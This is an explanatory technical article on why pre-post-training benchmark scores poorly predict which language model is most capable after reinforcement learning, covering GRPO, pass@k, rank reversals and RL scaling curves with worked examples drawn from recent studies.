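# Why tests run before post-training poorly predict which AI model will be most capable after reinforcement learning

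## How a model is trained and tested before and after reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build one in two phases. They first train it to predict a very large body of existing text, which produces a base model. In the second phase, post-training, they train the base model to follow instructions, work through hard problems and use software tools. Much of the gain in this phase now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program marks its attempts.

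Developers also test the base model before post-training starts, partly to decide whether to continue with it. The model with the best early scores often does not finish as the best model. Two models can swap places between the tests before and after post-training (a rank reversal), and across a larger group the early ranking can be a weak predictor of the final one.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that comes next in the text. This procedure doesn't reward the model for answering questions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a base model that receives a question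 about the capital of France and continues with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions usually come in lists.

Mid-training is a shorter, later stage of the same procedure, using selected data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents it unusually fully because the Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage of its Olmo models. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Its mid-training mix contained only 100 billion tokens, including mathematics and coding problems, instructions and worked reasoning. Some of this data was included specifically to prepare the model for post-training.

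Although mid-training is a small stage, it can change test scores a lot. In *ArchSpace* (2026), which compares model designs, mid-training raised the average base score of a Qwen3.5 baseline from 27.9 to 46.3 and that of an Olmo 3 baseline from 26.2 to 40.5. Some of the rise may come from a longer input limit in the second test, but the gap between the two models also grew from 1.7 points to 5.8. Scores from before and after mid-training are both "base model" scores, so two developers who publish such scores may have measured at quite different points in training.

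Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, using the same next-token prediction objective as in pretraining. This teaches the model to answer a prompt instead of continuing it, and to use the expected format. Many developers then add preference tuning, which shifts the model towards the better of two answers to the same prompt.

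Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at solving problems. Each problem needs an automatic check, such as a known answer for a mathematics question or a set of tests for a program.

The order of these stages varies. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made from one base model. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to make R1-Zero, but for R1 it did a round of SFT before each of two rounds of reinforcement learning. A pre-RL score, meaning any benchmark result from before reinforcement learning, can therefore come from the base model or from a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that has had some SFT.

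A model's score after reinforcement learning also depends on how much of that training it has had. Olmo 3's base stages took about 47 days and its post-training about nine, but after the release the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the stronger result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The standard method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1 and the Olmo team used with modifications. In each step, the model writes a group of complete answers, often eight or sixteen, to every problem in a batch, with some randomness so that the answers differ. A program then checks each answer and gives it a reward, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

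The important part is the comparison. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation

In Verma's example, four answers to one problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make every token of the correct answers somewhat more probable and every token of the wrong answers somewhat less probable. A limit on the change in a token's relative probability, typically around 20%, keeps one batch from changing the model too much. The slightly altered model then generates the next batch of answers, and the cycle repeats.

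All the answers in a group respond to the same problem, so the group average accounts for how hard the problem is. But if the answers are all right or all wrong, each has an advantage of zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's test scores substantially and quickly. Wang and colleagues report that the largest Qwen3 model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 170 steps of reinforcement learning with only 3,995 training problems. That 15-point gain is far larger than the gap that often separates rival base models.

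### Testing a base model and testing a finished one

A base model continues text, so developers test it in ways that need only continuation. The most direct measure is prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives a known piece of text a higher probability. A common version is bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. If a model gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1/16, it scores four bits over four bytes, or 1 bit per byte. At a probability of 1/4, the score improves to 0.5. Ettinger and colleagues use this measure for small experimental models, which still score at chance level on many ordinary tests.

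The second standard type of test is multiple-choice questions that test knowledge. The best known is MMLU, which contains exam questions across many subjects. The evaluator can check which option the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't need to write anything. For tasks that require a written answer, the evaluator puts a few worked examples before the question so that the model can answer it by continuing the pattern.

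Finished models are given different tests. The Olmo team's list includes competition mathematics, where the model may reason at length before it answers, as well as programming problems, instruction-following tests and open-ended chat. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent benchmark of real software faults, the model has to explore a code repository, edit files and run commands over many steps until the project's tests pass. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) found in *Before They Can Solve* that base models score close to zero on this benchmark in the usual set-up, because they cannot reliably operate the tools.

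The early and late scores therefore often measure different activities. Even when the benchmark has the same name, the test conditions usually differ. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2, but Olmo 3.1 Think wrote out long reasoning and was tested under the protocol for finished models.

### Pass@k and rank correlation

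Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Pass@k matters because it can distinguish a model that succeeds once in twenty tries from one that never succeeds, even though both have a low pass@1.

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to measure pass@1 and compute 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this gives results that are consistently too low, and used an unbiased estimator instead. The evaluator collects n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

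pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two are correct. Pass@1 is 0.2. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten and 56 ways to choose five from the eight wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The obvious formula would have given 0.67.

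A base model's pass@1 and pass@8 scores can differ widely. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, adapted SWE-bench Verified so that base models could attempt it by continuing a text log. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 7.4% of tasks at pass@1 and 24.2% at pass@8, but solved none in all eight runs. MiMo-V2.5-Base solved 37.7% at pass@1 and 59.4% at pass@8, and solved 82 tasks in all eight runs.

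To compare two orderings of the same models, researchers mostly use Spearman's rank correlation. It runs from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for opposite ones. Without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models keep their order except that the top two swap, two of the differences are 1 and two are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

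Picking the early leader would still have meant picking the wrong model, although that level of agreement is good enough for many purposes. Something similar happened in *No Second Run* (2026), an account of one large pretraining run by the groups SII and Xinxu AI. The team scored 13 checkpoints from one stage of the run as base models and again after a small amount of supervised fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.796, but the checkpoint in first place fell to third, and the one in sixth rose to first. The exact places deserve little weight because the differences were small and the team did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Still, the result illustrates how the best base model may not be the best after further training, even when the correlation is high.

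### The prediction problem

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, who also propose a rubric-based predictor of their own, put the problem in formal terms. Take a set of base models θ₁ to θₙ and a target task T. Let PostTrain(θ, T) be the model that results from post-training θ for that task, and let S_gen be its score afterwards. The aim is to find a score S(θ, T), computable on the base model alone, such that for any two models

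S(θᵢ, T) > S(θⱼ, T) implies S_gen(PostTrain(θᵢ, T)) > S_gen(PostTrain(θⱼ, T))

In words, the early score should put the models in the order that their post-training results will.

The term PostTrain in the definition treats post-training as one fixed procedure for every model, but in practice each developer has its own recipe and stopping point. For instance, Qwen 2.5 32B beat Olmo 3 on MATH by 56.7 to 43.8 as a base model, but the finished version of Qwen scored 80.2 and that of Olmo scored 96.2. This rank reversal may reflect the recipes as much as the base models, because the two teams post-trained their models differently. The same caution applies to the results of Yu and colleagues, who compared ten public base models with their makers' own finished versions. The rank correlation between the early score and the finished models' SWE-bench results ranged from 0.830 down to −0.394, depending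 on which ordinary coding test they used for the early score.

A good predictor is most immediately useful to developers, who have to choose a base model or checkpoint before they can see what it will become. Each post-training run takes computing time and engineering work, and the stakes are higher in pretraining. According to *No Second Run*, a full pretraining run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and most projects can do only one. The paper argues that the run should aim for headroom, meaning how much the model can still gain from post-training, and that pursuing a higher current score can work against this. For example, a developer might mix in fine-tuning data too early. Developers face the same choice again after SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes cases where more passes over the same examples raised the score before reinforcement learning and sometimes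 lowered the score after it.

Thorough testing is slow, so evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, such as serious help with a cyberattack, must also decide which models to examine and at what stage. If early scores ranked models reliably, evaluators could concentrate on the highest scorers. If they don't, a model that looked unremarkable before post-training may be the one that needed attention, and a test at that stage may miss abilities that better elicitation (prompting, tools or further training that brings out an ability) would have shown. Choosing wrongly can leave a dangerous model unexamined, whereas a developer who chooses wrongly mostly wastes money.

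The two groups need slightly different predictions. A developer choosing between two checkpoints needs to know only which will be more capable after reinforcement learning. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will cross some threshold of danger needs to predict how capable it will be, regardless of how it ranks against other models. Both predictions differ from an estimate of headroom, which is how much a model will improve, since a weak model may improve a lot and still finish last.

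A simple learning curve makes the distinction concrete. *No Second Run* fits the scores of a model during fine-tuning with

s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N/N₀)

where N is the amount of post-training data, N₀ is the amount at the first measurement, b is the score at that point and k is the gain from each tenfold increase. Imagine that model A has b = 50 and k = 5, while model B has b = 44 and k = 8. After ten times the initial data A leads by 55 to 52. After a hundred times they are level at 60, and after a thousand times B leads by 68 to 65. B gains more at every stage, but which model is ahead depends entirely on when training stops.

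This straight line cannot continue indefinitely, because scores have a maximum. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues describe an S-shaped curve from Khatri and colleagues, with separate terms for the starting score, the ceiling and the speed of improvement. A pre-RL score measures the first term, but whether it also helps predict the other two has to be tested.

An experiment can easily answer one of the three questions and leave the others open. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with extra mid-training began reinforcement learning about two points ahead of its counterpart on SWE-bench Verified and held that lead at all 20 steps. This is some evidence about which model is ahead early on. With one random seed and only 20 steps, it is not evidence that the mid-training increased what reinforcement learning could add, and the paper does not claim that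 it did.

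## How much rankings change, and how the order depends on the amount of training

The measured change in rankings ranges from none to a case in which the weakest of five models finished first. Large gaps between models are more likely than small ones to persist after further training. The type of further training also matters. Several of the larger comparisons stop after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which costs much less than reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about how reinforcement learning would change the rankings.

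### Checkpoints from one pretraining run

*No Second Run* ranked 23 checkpoints of 801-30B before and after a small SFT run with no reinforcement learning. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.796 for the 13 earlier checkpoints but only 0.438 for the 10 later ones. Among the later checkpoints, the one from step 270,000 fell from first to sixth after SFT, while the last one, from step 345,000, rose from third to first.

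In the earlier group, step 210,000 rose from sixth to first, but the differences in points were small. Its base score was 0.65 points lower than that of step 159,000, which led before SFT (60.76 against 61.41), and its post-SFT score was 0.61 points higher (66.83 against 66.22). Without repeated seeds, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

The base score averages 22 benchmarks and the post-SFT score averages 13, so some of the change in rankings may come from the different tests. The two correlations are also hard to compare, because the team gave the earlier checkpoints two passes over the SFT data and the later ones only one. The later checkpoints' base scores span just 1.2 points, so a small error can move a checkpoint several places in the ranking.

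Still, noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Sorting the checkpoints only by how long they had trained gives an order that correlates at about 0.96 with the post-SFT ranking in both groups. Pretraining was apparently still improving the models in ways that the base benchmarks no longer showed. Between steps 243,000 and 345,000, the base score fluctuated around 65 while the post-SFT score rose from 70.54 to 72.93. The team calls this "false stagnation". A developer who watched only the base score might have stopped the run too early.

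The ranking held up much better when the team compared different models. It fine-tuned six base models, including its own, on the same SFT data, and on 13 standard benchmarks they ranked in exactly the order of their base scores. The base scores ranged from 55.7 to 76.7, a far wider spread than among the checkpoints. But the order changed on five more specialised tests, which cover long documents, factual recall and learning from supplied material. 801-30B overtook Qwen3.5 for first place, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning dropped from third to last. The rank correlation between the base order and the order on these five tests is 0.6. So even with large gaps and identical SFT data, the early ranking was reliable only for abilities similar to the ones it measured.

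The team also tried to make the base score depend less on how the benchmark was run. An evaluator can compare the probabilities of fixed answers, show the model worked examples first, or just ask the question. The method that gives the highest score can change during pretraining, as it did for the programming test HumanEval. The team therefore ran every available version at each checkpoint and kept the best result for each benchmark. This should reduce the penalty for an unfamiliar format, although the best of several noisy scores will tend to be a little too high.

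### A reversal after reinforcement learning

In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) prepared one base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, in five ways and then gave all five versions the same reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics problems.

The preparation used 152,000 long reasoning traces and 421,000 short solutions from the mathematics site Art of Problem Solving. Another language model had written the traces, all of which reached the correct answer. The short solutions give a derivation without the thinking behind it. One version of the model trained only on the long traces, a second on the short solutions and then the long traces, and a third on both mixed together. The other two versions started from the first and trained to predict the next token or the next sentence of the short solutions, with a reward for correct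 predictions.

The version with mixed data had the lowest average score over nine benchmarks before RLVR, 27.5, while the others scored between 45.9 and 48.8. After RLVR it had the highest, 61.1, a gain of more than 33 points. The others gained between 3.3 and 10.3.

The other four versions finished in the same order they started in. The rank correlation across all five is still exactly zero, because one model moved from last to first and pushed each of the others down a place. With so few models, misjudging one can make the early score look worthless even when it ranks the rest correctly. But this error matters to a developer who wants the strongest model, because the early score ranked that model last.

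Tang and colleagues attribute the low starting score to formatting. The long traces mark where the reasoning begins and ends and give the answer in a standard form, but the short solutions do neither. After training on both together, the model sometimes skipped its reasoning or formatted its answers inconsistently. RLVR quickly corrected these problems, and accuracy rose at the same time. In the training curves, the mixed version is behind the others early in RLVR and ahead of them later.

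A repaired format would explain why the model trained on mixed data caught up, but not why it went ahead. The researchers suggest it went ahead because it had kept more of what it learned from the short solutions. They tested two of the finished models on 100 problems from the short-solution data. The model trained on mixed data scored 68.6, and the model trained on the long traces last scored 59.2. Training on the long traces last seems to have overwritten some of what that model had learned from the short solutions, and RLVR did not restore it.

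The finding that the lowest scorer had the most room to improve looks fairly solid, since the gains differ so much. That version's first place is less secure, because the runner-up averaged 58.3 over the nine benchmarks and tied with it at 87.5 on the AIME 2024 competition. The study used only mathematical training data and one ratio of short solutions to long traces. All five versions came from the same base model, so the result concerns how preparation changes what RLVR can add and doesn't directly compare base models. The post-SFT score is not always this misleading. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, it explained 43% of the variation in post-RL results.

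### When prediction loss helps and when it misleads

Besides benchmarks, developers watch another early measure, perplexity, which is prediction loss on a different scale. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and larger models generally have lower perplexity and better results after fine-tuning.

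Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining indicators still predict fine-tuning outcomes among models of the same size in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, a study from Google DeepMind and two universities. They made 50 variants of a model with one billion weights by continuing its pretraining with different training objectives, mixes of sources and data filtering. They then applied SFT, without reinforcement learning, for three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, answering questions from retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory.

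For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of the fifty variants, the researchers checked whether the model with the lower perplexity was also the better one after SFT. The lower-perplexity model was worse in 67% of pairs for commonsense reasoning, 62% for retrieved documents and 65% for answers from memory, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Perplexity was even less accurate on pairs with a large difference after SFT, which should have been the easiest to predict.

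An error rate this far above 50% means that lower perplexity tended to go with worse performance after fine-tuning. This is probably because some variants were trained on next-token prediction and others were trained wholly or partly on filling in missing stretches of text. Ordinary perplexity favours models trained on next-token prediction, whereas training on filling gaps seems to have helped with fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues computed perplexity on missing stretches of text instead, it correctly predicted the better model in 61% to 70% of pairs. Most developers use next-token prediction throughout, so the error rate of over 60% is probably not typical of the choices they face.

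Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found nearly the opposite, using reinforcement learning as the later stage. They worked mainly with chess, where they could train many small models through every stage. The models, which had between 5 million and 1 billion weights, first learned to predict moves in human games. They then had SFT on reasoning traces made of chess moves, followed by reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was correct.

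In these models, lower prediction loss on human games went with better puzzle-solving after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning the researchers considered and 0.99 at the largest, which was ten thousand times the smallest. They saw a similar pattern in 14 checkpoints of a mathematics model with one billion weights.

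The two results are compatible. The models in the chess study differed in size and amount of pretraining, but they all learned the same objective from the same kind of data, so a lower loss meant that a model had learned more of the same thing. The models in the Google study had learned different things, so their losses did not measure them on a common scale. A developer choosing between checkpoints of one run is in a situation closer to the chess study, and has more reason to trust the loss than someone comparing models from rival companies, whose data and methods differ.

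Shen and colleagues also report that pretraining loss was less closely related to the puzzle score after SFT but before reinforcement learning than to the score after a lot of reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the 801-30B checkpoints, where the length of training predicted better than the base benchmarks did. Within a single run, the benchmark score just before post-training may be one of the noisier measures.

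### Learning curves that cross

All of these results compare a score at one point with a score at another. In between, each model follows a learning curve. Two models switch order when their curves cross, which requires the one that starts lower to improve faster.

In the chess study, models that started higher usually improved faster, so the gaps between them tended to widen and the early order became clearer with more training. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning produced larger gains in models pretrained on more data, with a correlation of 0.84 between the gain and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. In other comparisons, the model that starts lower improves faster. Models from different families, such as Qwen and Llama, can gain very different amounts from the same reinforcement learning.

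The 801-30B team observed both patterns in one pair of models during SFT. It used the straight line introduced earlier, s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N/N₀), to describe scores on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. At step 55, 801-30B scored 31.3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0. But 801-30B gained 8.62 points per tenfold increase in steps, while Qwen3 gained 3.33. From step 697 on, 801-30B was ahead at every shared checkpoint, and at step 3,485 it led by 48.7 to 46.3.

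On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the same two models widened instead of reversing. 801-30B led by 27.0 to 0 at step 30 and also learned faster, so by step 1,922 it led by 43.4 to 8.8.

Rearranging the formula gives the amount of data a model needs to reach a target score s*:

N* = N₀ · 10^((s* − b)/k)

The 801-30B team uses this to compare how efficiently models learn, but which model is more efficient depends on the target score. Of the two invented models in the previous section, A has b = 50 and k = 5, and B has b = 44 and k = 8. A needs less data to reach a score of 55, at 10 times the initial amount compared with about 24 times for B. But B needs less to reach 65, at about 420 times the initial amount compared with 1,000 times for A.

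The straight line is useful for describing a crossing after the fact, but less useful for predicting when it will happen. Lines drawn with the measured slopes through the two models' first BFCL scores cross near step 2,450, but the actual crossing came by step 697. Because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, small departures from a straight line can move the crossing by many steps.

### A curve for reinforcement learning

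The S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning mentioned earlier, also called a sigmoid, comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, where one GPU-hour is one specialised processor running for an hour. The curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after an amount C of computing power has gone into reinforcement learning. In the main experiments, the researchers measured it on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. The other symbols have these meanings:

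- R₀ is the success rate at the start of the curve.
- A is the ceiling, the rate that the curve approaches with unlimited training.
- C_mid is the amount of training at which the model has made half of its total gain, so a smaller value means faster progress.
- B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 90% of its gain when C is nine times C_mid. If B is 2, it gets there at three times C_mid.

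An early score is at best a loose estimate of R₀. Khatri and colleagues usually left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run out of their fits, when the success rate rises quickly and does not follow the later curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under certain simplifying assumptions, a benchmark score approximately follows this kind of sigmoid, but there too the fitted R₀ need not equal the base model's score. The other three parameters describe how the model responds to training, and a single test before training cannot measure them.

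Khatri and colleagues found that one training run could overtake another even when both started from the same base model and only the training method differed. When they raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually did better than it had with the shorter limit. Similarly, small batches of problems sometimes looked better than large ones early in training but fell behind later. In one comparison, a more precise numerical format in the model's final layer raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

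So A depends on the combination of base model, training data and method, and a ranking of base models under one method may not hold under another. A large enough difference in model size can outweigh the effects of data and method. The researchers also trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which passed the final performance of their 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

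### How far early training can be extrapolated

If the early part of a reinforcement learning run predicted the rest, a developer could run a short trial on each candidate model and calculate which would win. Khatri and colleagues had considerable success predicting later results from early ones. In their largest run, they fitted a curve to the success rate over the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the actual success rate levelled off near 0.65. In many smaller runs, they fitted the first 8,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 16,000, and the later results also followed the curve closely. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as uncertain.

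The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the type of curve. A power law, which researchers usually use for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or perfect performance, when fitted to the same first half of the largest run.

These forecasts, though, needed the first half of a training run to predict the rest. That is useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but choosing among ten base models this way would require half of a full run for each one. The forecasts also covered only problems like those in training. The researchers saw similar trends on outside tests such as AIME 2024, but studied them less thoroughly.

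Later work gives reasons for caution about longer forecasts. Shen and colleagues argue that the ceiling cannot be estimated reliably until a run is long enough to start levelling off. Most of their own chess runs were too short for this, so they fitted a straight line to the part they observed. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fitted its sigmoids to the first 71% of the data points on average. Where unstable runs did not fit the curve at all, the paper used the best score each had reached.

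Long-range forecasts can be badly wrong even in pretraining, which is usually smoother than reinforcement learning. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fits a sigmoid to a model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, over the first 80,000 training steps. The curve matched those steps well but overestimated accuracy at 1.4 million steps by about 11 percentage points. On Winogrande, another commonsense test, the error was only about 2 points. The forecast extended to more than 17 times the number of steps used for fitting, compared with a factor of two in the reinforcement learning study.

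*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports a broader test of how well language models and conventional curve-fitting methods forecast training runs. For reward curves during reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13 (higher is better). The forecasters also could not reliably predict which runs would fail. These results are much less encouraging than those of Khatri and colleagues, who chose their training method partly because it was stable and predictable.

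There is similar evidence from outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to play two video games and predicted performance at up to a hundred times more compute. The predictions worked only when they rated agents by how often one outscored another, using the Elo system from chess. They could not extrapolate the average game score. In one of the games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and the researchers argue against expecting a reliable scaling law in every environment.

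Early results in reinforcement learning seem to predict the near future of a stable run well. I would not expect them to show which of two models has the higher ceiling unless both are already well past the early phase of fast improvement.

### A worked example

Two invented models illustrate the difficulty. Model 1 has R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.55 and C_mid = 1. Model 2 has R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.75 and C_mid = 4. B is 1 for both, and C is in arbitrary units of reinforcement learning compute.

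| Training compute C | Model 1 | Model 2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | Model 1 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.310 | Model 1 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.475 | Model 1 |
| 16 | 0.535 | 0.640 | Model 2 |
| 64 | 0.546 | 0.718 | Model 2 |

At C = 4, for example, model 1 has made 4/5 of its total gain of 0.25, so its success rate is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Model 2 has made half of its gain of 0.55, so its success rate is 0.20 + 0.275 = 0.475. The curves cross at about C = 5.1, where both models succeed 51% of the time.

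A short trial would strengthen the case for the wrong model, Model 1, because its lead grows from 0.10 before any reinforcement learning to 0.115 at C = 1. Model 2 has made only a fifth of its eventual gain by then, and its curve gives little sign of its higher ceiling.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, warn that a higher score can reflect a higher ceiling, more efficient training or a change in how the score was measured. Model 1 leads early because it starts better and improves faster, but its ceiling is lower. Measurement played a large part in the real case of Tang and colleagues' mixed-data model, where much of the initial deficit came from the format of the model's answers.

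If the model that starts lower has the higher ceiling, the two curves must cross, but training may stop before they do. Which of these two models is more capable after reinforcement learning therefore depends on the training budget. Model 1 is the better choice for a budget of 4, and model 2 is better for a budget of 16.

The computing budget also affects when a developer should stop pretraining. For the chess model with 20 million weights, Shen and colleagues found that the best share of the total budget to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 5% at a small budget to 32% at larger ones. The best checkpoint to start reinforcement learning from therefore depended partly on how much computing power was left.

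Reinforcement learning budgets have grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in compute between two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. In the worked example, a tenfold increase from C = 4 takes model 1 from 0.025 ahead to 0.156 behind. A ranking that was correct for one generation of post-training can therefore be wrong for the next, even when the base models are the same.

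## Why reinforcement learning depends on successes the base model rarely shows

A model that scores lower than another before reinforcement learning can still surpass it afterward. One reason is that training needs at least an occasional success to build on, and a problem the model solves once in twenty attempts provides one while adding very little to its initial score. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore gain quite different amounts from training, depending on whether each succeeds often on a few problems or occasionally on many.

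### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

GRPO, the standard method, learns only from differences in reward between a group of answers to the same problem, so if all 16 answers in a group are wrong, that problem doesn't change the weights.

If one of the 16 answers is correct, the average reward becomes 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24, which gives the correct answer an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong answer about −0.26. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, but only if the model produces one.

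If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in a group of G attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^G

A model that solves one problem once in 1,000 tries and another once in 20 will nearly always fail at both on a single attempt. In groups of 16 attempts, it solves the first problem at least once in about 1.6% of groups and the second in about 56%, or 35 times as often.

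Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small Qwen model a task that it never solved before training. They described a network of ten paths, each ten points long, leading out from a centre, and asked for the path to one endpoint. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the model's success rate at zero.

Three methods that should work better when rewards are scarce also failed. Two of them reward an intermediate step if attempts that continue from it succeed more often, but no attempt succeeded. For one of these methods, the researchers then had more capable models complete the attempts. Steps now received different rewards, but the small model still didn't learn the task and often ended up repeating the same characters.

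Adding an equal number of easier problems, with five paths of five points each, worked without changing the algorithm. Other easy problems didn't help. When the easy networks had only two paths, the model learned to check two branches and stop, and when the paths were only two points long, it learned a simple lookup. Neither habit helped with the original task. So a success rate of zero on a hard problem doesn't determine whether reinforcement learning can teach the model to solve it, because that also depends on the other problems in the training set.

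### How the lower-scoring model can finish first

Suppose a hypothetical model X solves 30% of the problems in a test on every attempt and never solves the rest. Another hypothetical model, Y, can solve 80% of the problems, but succeeds on only a quarter of its attempts at each.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| pass@16 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| pass@1 if every possible success becomes reliable | 0.30 | 0.80 |

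Y's pass@1 is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, and its pass@16 is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75^16), or about 0.79. X scores the same however many attempts it gets. If training only makes every possible success reliable, Y finishes at 80%, 50 points ahead of X. Under GRPO, X could not improve, because each of its groups would be entirely right or entirely wrong. About 79% of Y's groups would contain both right and wrong answers.

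Real training is messier, because practice on some problems helps with others and many possible successes never become reliable. But *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The experiment used an invented arithmetic with eleven relabelled numbers, so that the model could not rely on mathematics it already knew. In half of the problems, the model was given a starting number and had to find the result of several operations. In the other half, it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

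The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach one version of the model to work forwards from the start and another to work backwards from the result. They trained a third version on examples of both methods, assigned to problems at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems. On longer problems, the mixed version scored 47.0, the forward version 57.0 and the backward version 24.5. After reinforcement learning on the longer problems, the mixed version scored 95.7, the forward version 58.3 and the backward version 50.8.

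The forward version resembled model X. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 97% of the longer problems that asked for a result and 11% of those that asked for a starting number, and training barely changed these figures. The mixed version had a good method for each kind of problem but chose between the two methods at random. It learned which method suited which problem in about 40 training steps, then became more accurate at carrying them out. This gain in accuracy required hard training problems. When trained only on short problems, the mixed version reached just 60.0 on the longer test.

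### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

Model Y gained a lot without learning to solve any new problems. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than this. If it only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model's pass@k at a large k limits the pass@1 the model can reach after training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the best-known evidence for such a limit. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts per problem.

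In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. The model became more reliable on many problems but stopped solving some that it had occasionally solved before training. Nearly all the AIME 2024 competition problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve. In a check of only two problems, the trained model's answers also resembled those the base model was already most likely to give, judging by their probability under the base model.

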